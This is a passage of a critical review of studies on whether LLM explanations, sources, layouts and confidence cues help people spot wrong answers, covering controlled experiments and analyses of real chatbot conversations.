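Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry papers of a very competitive entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates recruited online, who knew the basics of these subjects. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct verdict. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw the answers in a different form:

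- the answer alone
- the answer with its reasoning trace, the working that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers
- the answer with a summary of the trace, similar to what the largest AI companies show their users
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

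The results, with right and wrong answers kept apart, were:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

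Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". If traces had merely persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too, but it stayed at 54% while acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points. One-sided explanations fit the conclusion better because people accepted slightly more wrong answers with them, but acceptance of right answers rose much more.

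The paper also defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This was 47.3% for answers shown alone and between 40.9% and 43.9% for answers shown with any of the four kinds of explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for answers alone to people knowing too little to judge them. That is a reasonable account, but it implies that the explanations gave people some useful information.

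People accepted wrong answers least often when given two-sided explanations, but this advantage is uncertain because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% about three times in ten, even before accounting for each person giving several verdicts. The main results include no significance tests. The increases of about 14 points in acceptance of right answers are harder to attribute to chance.

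Some of the reasons given against an answer did not point to a real problem. For a correctly solved integral, the two-sided explanation included the warning that someone might misapply a symmetry property or make a mistake in integration by parts. A model can write warnings like these about almost any solution. Even so, the share of wrong answers that people accepted was 11 percentage points lower with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, while the share of right answers they accepted was only 6 points lower.

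Whether judging answers this way is useful depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose 80% of its answers were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. They would judge 69% of answers correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations, but they would be correct 80% of the time if they accepted every answer. Per hundred answers, people with traces would catch about 9 errors and reject 20 right answers. Using traces this way would be better than accepting everything only if an accepted error did more than twice as much harm as a rejected right answer.

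Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said it had for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had played no part in finding the answers. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often when they called it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%).

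This fits the idea that a feeling of understanding makes answers seem true. However, people judged the answer before they rated its trace, so accepting an answer may have made them more inclined to call its trace helpful.

### A balanced measure of verifiability

Accepting everything from an accurate model yields mostly correct verdicts, but it doesn't catch a single error. A measure of how well explanations help people judge answers must therefore give errors enough weight. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose one. A rater first judges an answer alone, and a rater then judges it with its explanation. The first verdicts sort the answers into four groups:

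- wrong answers that the rater accepted (false positives, FP)
- wrong answers that the rater rejected (true negatives, TN)
- right answers that the rater rejected (false negatives, FN)
- right answers that the rater accepted (true positives, TP)

Within each group, one calculates $v$, the share of correct verdicts when the explanation is present. Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four shares:

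$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. With explanation style A, the rater accepts all 100. With style B, the rater doubts a few of the right answers but notices some of the wrong ones.

| Group | Answers | Correct verdicts, style A | Correct verdicts, style B |
|---|---|---|---|
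| Right, accepted at first | 80 | 80 (100%) | 76 (95%) |
| Right, rejected at first | 10 | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) |
| Wrong, rejected at first | 4 | 0 (0%) | 3 (75%) |
| Wrong, accepted at first | 6 | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| All answers | 100 | 90% | 89% |
| $v_{\text{bal}}$ | | 0.50 | 0.725 |

By overall accuracy, style A looks slightly better. By balanced verifiability it scores 0.50, no better than random verdicts, while style B scores 0.725.

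Language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) were the raters in most of the study. To compare them with people, the researchers asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 math competition problems. When answers came with explanations, the models' judgments agreed moderately with the students' (0.50 after correction for chance). The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is small and the sample is tiny. These students could often solve the problems themselves, so they had less to gain from an explanation than Palod's participants did.

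Zhu and colleagues also measured verifiability at successive training stages of two open models, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on four datasets. They conclude that training after the base model doesn't consistently improve verifiability. Yet in their full results, the final version scores higher than the base model in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13.

The step from SFT to DPO is more worrying, because in all eight comparisons the raters did worse on wrong answers after DPO. The drop was about 2 to 8 percentage points, averaged over the two groups of wrong answers. The raters did better on right answers, so they tended to accept more answers of both kinds. The balanced score fell only on GSM8K, because on the other datasets the gain on right answers outweighed the loss on wrong ones.

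Wen's team found a similar rise in accepted errors after RLHF. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. But DPO also made the models more accurate, so the remaining mistakes may have been on harder questions, where errors are difficult to spot however well the explanation is written.

The most accurate models tended to score worst on balanced verifiability. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was right 95.9% of the time on GSM8K but scored 0.57. The comparison is less reliable at this level of accuracy, because half of the score depends on the very few wrong answers.

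### What made errors easier to spot

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote explanations from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, leaving the final answers unchanged. Three of the rewrites changed the presentation. One used formal language and consistent terms, one set out numbered steps, and one removed repetition and filler.

Two other rewrites added information. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compared the explanation with other answers to the same question and marked the steps that looked doubtful. In "oracle-rephrase", Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked every claim, and the rewritten explanation carried a visible note beside each claim that was wrong or that it couldn't verify. These are the lowest and highest changes in balanced verifiability among the three models:

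| Rewrite | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Less repetition | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
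| Oracle-rephrase | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

(The researchers used oracle-rephrase only on the two factual datasets.)

The rewrite in formal language is the closest to a test of fluency alone, because its instructions forbade any change to the reasoning or the values. It had no consistent effect, but the raters were language models, so the result doesn't show whether smoother wording sways people.

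Comparing several answers helped in mathematics, where a faulty calculation often leads to a different result from the other attempts. It didn't reliably help with facts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model lacked the information to identify false claims. The gain in mathematics also came with some loss of accuracy in judging right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, correct verdicts rose by about 11 percentage points in both groups of wrong answers but fell by 5 and 2 points in the two groups of right ones.

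The fact-checking notes improved the score for every model. The notes pointed out many errors that a stronger model had already found, which helps explain the improvement. This suggests that fact-checking can help readers when a better checker is available, but it doesn't make a model's own explanations easier to check.

### Longer explanations

Longer explanations can raise readers' confidence without helping them find errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The answers were to trivia questions and exam questions from MMLU, and came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models.

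When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own probabilities, which participants didn't see, distinguished them much better (AUC 0.75 to 0.78).

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short explanations, and least confident in those with no reasons.

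People were no better at telling which answers were right when they saw long explanations than when they saw no reasons. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.23 for this difference, which means the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

The long explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added content. Participants also had limited ability to use those reasons. On the MMLU questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

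That may explain why Palod's participants benefited more from explanations. They had studied the basics of the subjects, so some could follow part of a solution. A reader who knows little about a specialized topic can judge an explanation only by its general appearance.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that matching the stated certainty to the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate. They based this finding on the cases from the second experiment in which the two matched, rather than on a new experiment.

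### Contradictions and sources

Readers who can't tell whether an explanation is right may still notice that it contradicts itself, or click on a link it provides. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person ended up giving the same wrong answer.

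One person became suspicious because ChatGPT answered simple questions inconsistently. In one reply, it stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted them twice. Another person accepted a wrong answer about grains of rice on a Go board until they learned from a source that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave its answer with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search for anything else.

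| Feature of the reply | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but by less than with an explanation | Lower |

This is stronger evidence than Palod's that explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers, because the sample was larger and each person saw answers both with and without explanations. The type of question may also have mattered, since someone with basic knowledge can sometimes spot a wrong step in a calculation, but an invented population figure looks much like a real one. Explanations and sources also made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

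People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or when there was none. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers did not add the contradictions themselves. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain them. Those three may have differed from the others in other ways. For instance, their questions may have made people doubtful from the start.

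If contradictions put readers on guard, that would help explain why Wen's evaluators missed more errors after RLHF made the arguments more coherent.

Sources can help only if they are relevant and readers open them. In the think-aloud sessions, people reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in seven of those they had checked sources. In four other cases, people looked at the sources and still agreed with a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also note that participants in an earlier study of AI search rarely clicked on links. Votes for irrelevant citations in Search Arena suggest that readers may trust an answer more because it has sources, even if they haven't checked them.

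### Layouts that help people find errors

A page of plain reasoning takes effort to check, even for a reader with all the necessary knowledge. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and changed its layout. They used school word problems from GSM8K, such as finding the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The bathroom is 5 feet by 10 feet, so its area is 50 square feet. Someone checking a solution must notice, for example, if a step leaves out the conversion from inches to feet.

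The analysis covered 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each saw ten solutions in one of four layouts: ordinary text, interactive text that highlighted key numbers and showed one step at a time, simple program code, or a diagram in which arrows connected the quantities. For each solution, students said whether it was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Wrong step found | Average time per solution |
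|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People did significantly better at both tasks with each of the three interactive layouts than with ordinary text. The time they took with each layout didn't differ significantly from the time they took with ordinary text.

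The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average, so a layout that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. Whether students found the wrong step is a better measure, since solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss. The experiment provides little evidence on whether the layouts led students to reject correct solutions, because each student saw only one. The statistics also need checking, because the paper reports exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time.

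Zhu found that numbered steps slightly lowered verifiability on GSM8K, which seems to conflict with the benefit. But Zhu's raters were language models, which don't have to scroll back to the question or keep track of numbers by eye. Zhou's interfaces also did much more than number the steps.

It is unclear which feature helped the students most. The three interactive layouts didn't differ significantly in the share of correct verdicts, so the features they had in common may matter more than the choice between text, code and a diagram. All three kept the question in view beside the solution, listed its key quantities, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

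## Checking and challenging in real conversations

The students who compared layouts knew their job was to find errors. People who use a chatbot at work or at home usually have another goal, and nobody tells them to check the answers. Records of their conversations show how often they question an answer without being told to. Two studies from 2026 searched such records for features of an answer that are associated with more or less scrutiny.

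### Less scrutiny of finished products

In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. ("Fluency" here means skill at working with AI, not ease of reading.) Anthropic used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to identify whether the user in each conversation had shown any of 11 behaviours. Three of these are forms of scrutiny: noticing that Claude may be missing context, checking facts, and questioning its reasoning.

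In 1,209 of the conversations Claude had produced an "artifact", Anthropic's term for code, documents, interactive tools and similar products. The rates in Anthropic's charts are:

| The user... | With an artifact | Without an artifact | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| identified missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| questioned reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
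| clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| refined the result | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |

(Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

Users who received an artifact gave more guidance but questioned the result less. They checked facts about 40% less often than users who didn't receive one. With this many conversations, chance would rarely produce gaps as large as those in the three measures of scrutiny.

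The AI Fluency Index recorded whether a conversation produced an artifact without scoring how polished the output was, so a rough script counted as an artifact and a beautifully written reply in the chat did not. The press still took the result as proof that polish makes people careless. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors* told readers that checking falls as output looks more polished. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* invites the same misreading by naming the pattern "the artifact effect", although it also says that the data are only correlational.

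Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. Artifacts may come from tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a user interface. Or users may evaluate the result outside the conversation, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

The second explanation alone could account for the whole gap in fact-checking. Suppose users check facts in 12% of conversations about factual matters and 3% of conversations about design, whether or not there is an artifact. If factual matters make up 69% of the conversations without artifacts and 28% of those with them, the overall rates are 9.2% and 5.5%, as in the table. These shares are invented, but Anthropic did not compare conversations with and without artifacts on the same kind of task, so we can't rule them out from its figures.

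Running a program is often a better test than asking Claude whether it works, so the third explanation could mean that users scrutinize artifacts more than other answers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that, in a later study of Claude conversations, Stanford researchers found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This gives the explanation some indirect support, because someone who rewrites a draft has at least read it. However, the finding covers all kinds of output and relies on a model's reading of the chats.

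Adjusting for other differences could also make the gap larger. Across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they refined the result and in 3.2% of those where they didn't. Refinement was more common in conversations with artifacts, so if questioning depended only on refinement, users would have questioned Claude in 17.0% of those conversations and 15.6% of the rest. They actually questioned it less often when there was an artifact, by about 3 points, and adjusting for refinement would widen that gap to about 4.5 points. The artifact result may therefore understate or overstate any effect of a finished appearance.

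### Accepting, checking and challenging

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Ahana Biswas and Yu-Ru Lin of the University of Pittsburgh studied answers from several companies' chatbots, using two public collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that users had shared publicly, and the researchers used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 labelled pairs from 98,007 conversations.

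A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave each pair one of four labels. If the answer were "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as any atlas will confirm", the rules would work like this:

| The user's next message | Label |
|---|---|
| "How far is that from Melbourne?" | Accepting |
| "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?" | Checking |
| "No, it's Canberra." | Challenging |
| "What is your source? I think it's Canberra." | Challenging |
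| "ok" | Not qualifying |

A user accepts an answer by carrying on without visibly questioning it, whether or not they express agreement. A challenge can be mistaken, so "No, it's Sydney" would also count as one if the model had correctly named Canberra. The last label covers replies that are unrelated or too ambiguous to classify, and answers that contain nothing to check.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying pairs. The rate was higher in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%). People may share a conversation because they caught the chatbot in a mistake, which would raise the ShareChat figure.

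This rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 8.7%, which is the share of conversations in which the user checked facts at least once. Biswas and Lin counted individual replies and included every objection or correction. A programmer who writes "that still gives an error" has challenged the answer but probably hasn't checked a fact in Anthropic's sense.

### Appeals to authority without links

The false answer about Sydney mentions an atlas but doesn't link to it. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the qualifying answers made similar appeals to research, experts, reports or other outside authorities, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a link.

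The search for appeals to authority used a list of text patterns and made many mistakes. A person checked about 20 of the flagged answers, and only 67% appealed to an authority. At that rate, about 21% of all answers would contain a genuine appeal, or 16 such answers for every link. These figures are rough because the sample was small and nobody counted the appeals that the patterns missed.

The count of links may also be too low, because a chatbot can show its sources in a panel beside the answer, and a saved copy of the conversation may leave the panel out. ShareChat's records of ChatGPT and Gemini have no separate field for sources. Its records of Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, do have one, and only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers contained a web address in their text. Even with that field, 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with a citation-like phrase had no source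 of any kind in the record. The ratio of 24 to 1 therefore describes the saved text better than what users saw.

In these conversations, users checked and challenged answers that appealed to authority slightly more often than other answers, after adjustment for topic, model and answer length. Unsupported appeals could still win people's trust, as irrelevant citations seemed to do in Search Arena, and a phrase such as "experts agree" gives users even less to check than an irrelevant link.

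Answers with links also drew more scrutiny than answers without them. This may be because users who already doubted the chatbot asked for sources and kept doubting after it supplied links, so the difference doesn't establish that links make people suspicious.

### Uncertainty and confidence cues

Biswas and Lin use relative risk ratios to report how each feature of an answer relates to the user's next message. Dividing the chance that users check an answer by the chance that they accept it gives one number for answers with the feature and another for answers without it. The relative risk ratio is the first number divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the feature makes no difference.

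For uncertainty cues, meaning hedges and other statements of doubt, the ratio was 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. Suppose that out of 100 answers without such a cue, users accept 71, check 12 and challenge 17. That is 0.169 checks and 0.239 challenges for each accepted answer. Multiplying by the ratios gives 0.186 and 0.249 for answers with a cue. Out of 100 such answers, users would accept about 69.7, check 13.0 and challenge 17.4, so they would question just over one more answer per hundred when a cue is present.

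That is tiny compared with the effect of hedges in Zhou's controlled tests. One reason may be that the researchers counted a long answer as uncertain if it contained a single "may", even if the user's next message concerned a different sentence. By this measure, 62% of Grok's answers expressed uncertainty. A person who reviewed a small sample judged that only 72% of the flagged answers contained a real uncertainty cue. Errors of this kind mix hedged and plain answers together, which usually makes an association look weaker than it is.

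Confidence cues, such as "I am certain", were not clearly associated with checking (ratio 0.96, data compatible with 0.84 to 1.11). Users challenged confident answers slightly more often (ratio 1.08). If confident wording generally stopped people from questioning answers, both ratios should have been below 1.

However, when the researchers examined 11 versions of ChatGPT's models separately in WildChat, confident wording went with less scrutiny in six of them and with more in none. This result fits the experiments better, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of only one of the two collections. The evidence from real conversations on confident wording is therefore mixed.

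The ratios were much larger for refusals, at 1.83 for checking and 2.09 for challenging. When users wanted information, the ratio for challenging was 2.93. Anthropic reports that researchers at Oxford similarly found that users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Someone who argues with a refusal wants help that the chatbot has withheld, and may not doubt its facts. High scrutiny can therefore reflect frustration as well as care.

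The same cue could be associated with different replies in different tasks. In technical help, users were slightly more likely to check an uncertain answer (1.08) but less likely to challenge it (0.86). A person with a broken program may have no better solution to propose, so asking for clarification is the natural reply to "this may be a driver problem".

### Topic and conversation

The researchers also tried to predict the user's reply. They trained statistical models on four-fifths of the conversations and tested them on the rest, rotating until every conversation had been in the test set. They scored the predictions by AUC, which here measures how well they ranked one type of reply, such as challenges, above the others. The reported figure is an average over accepting, checking and challenging, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

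| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Features of the answer | 0.551 |
| Topic, purpose and position in the conversation | 0.592 |
| Both | 0.603 |
| Both, plus the model, the answer's length and whether the text was cut | 0.621 |

The user's purpose predicted the reply better than links, hedges and the other features did, but neither predicted it well. Predictions that used all the information would still put a random pair of replies in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. The data lacked much of what makes someone question an answer, including whether the answer is wrong.

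Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem reached this level 14.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% for those that began with writing.

That difference matters for Anthropic's result. Writing generally gets little scrutiny and technical work gets more, so documents would lower the rate of scrutiny for artifacts regardless of their appearance, while code would raise it. We can't tell which way the mix of tasks pushed the comparison without knowing how many artifacts were documents and how many were programs.

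Users also tend to challenge several answers in a row. They challenged 34.6% of answers immediately after challenging the previous one, but only 10.1% after accepting it, a gap of 24.6 points. One challenge may lead to another, or some conversations may just contain many challenges. To separate these explanations, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation. The gap was still 18.3 points, so about three-quarters of it came from differences between conversations. A user's habits, a difficult problem or a run of bad answers could all create such differences.

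### What chat records leave out

Neither study graded the answers, so their scrutiny rates don't measure overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and users question 29, the 29 could include all of the errors or none of them. A higher scrutiny rate doesn't imply more errors either. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a late 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. People may have brought harder problems to the newer model, or expected more of it.

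The records also omit any checking done outside the conversation. A user who looks up Australia's capital, finds that the answer is right and carries on is counted as accepting it, as is a user who never checks. A user who finds an error and leaves is missing from Biswas and Lin's data, because there is no next message to label. Researchers running the controlled tests of explanations could at least record which sources people opened and whether their final answers were right.

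Both studies depend on labels from language models. Anthropic gives no error rates for the behaviours in the *AI Fluency Index*. If users had checked facts in 9.2% of conversations both with and without artifacts, but the labelling model had detected only 60% of the cases in conversations with artifacts, it would have reported 5.5% there. Long stretches of code might make fact-checking harder to detect, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

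Anthropic reports that its tool for labelling conversations is sensitive to how researchers word a question, and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying chats. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. In the Oxford study, the company withheld all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. The two studies of scrutiny avoided forcing their labelling models to find something, since the models could answer that a behaviour was absent or that a reply didn't qualify.

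Biswas and Lin had their labels audited. A reviewer who could not see the model's labels agreed with 89% of those for checking, 92% for challenging, 81% for accepting and 92% for replies that didn't qualify. If these rates held across the whole sample, the true share of scrutiny would be between about 29% and 44%, depending on what the mislabelled replies really were. The published 28.7% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. But there was only one reviewer, so it is unknown whether a second would have separated checking from challenging in the same way.

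The people in the records may not be typical. Anthropic expects its sample to lean towards early adopters. It also found that WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and that questions that sorted WildChat conversations well sometimes produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations.

### An experiment on a live service

A chatbot company could test the effect of appearance directly by randomly assigning users to see the same content either as an artifact or as ordinary text in the chat. Both groups would, on average, have the same mix of tasks and habits of testing code, so a difference in scrutiny would have to come from the presentation. To study polish, the company could keep the format fixed and vary only how finished the product looked.

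If users check facts in about 9% of conversations, the experiment would need roughly 12,500 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. That is a small number of conversations for a large service.

A company can also record behaviour that never appears in a transcript, such as opening a source, running a program, editing a document or returning a day later to fix it. Automatic tests, or experts who don't know how users reacted, could then grade a sample of the answers. Comparing the grades with users' behaviour would show whether people question wrong answers more often than right ones, and whether presentation changes this. The company would not have to plant errors, because ordinary answers already contain some. It still could not see a user search the web in another window or ask a colleague, so it would have to survey some users about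 what they had checked.
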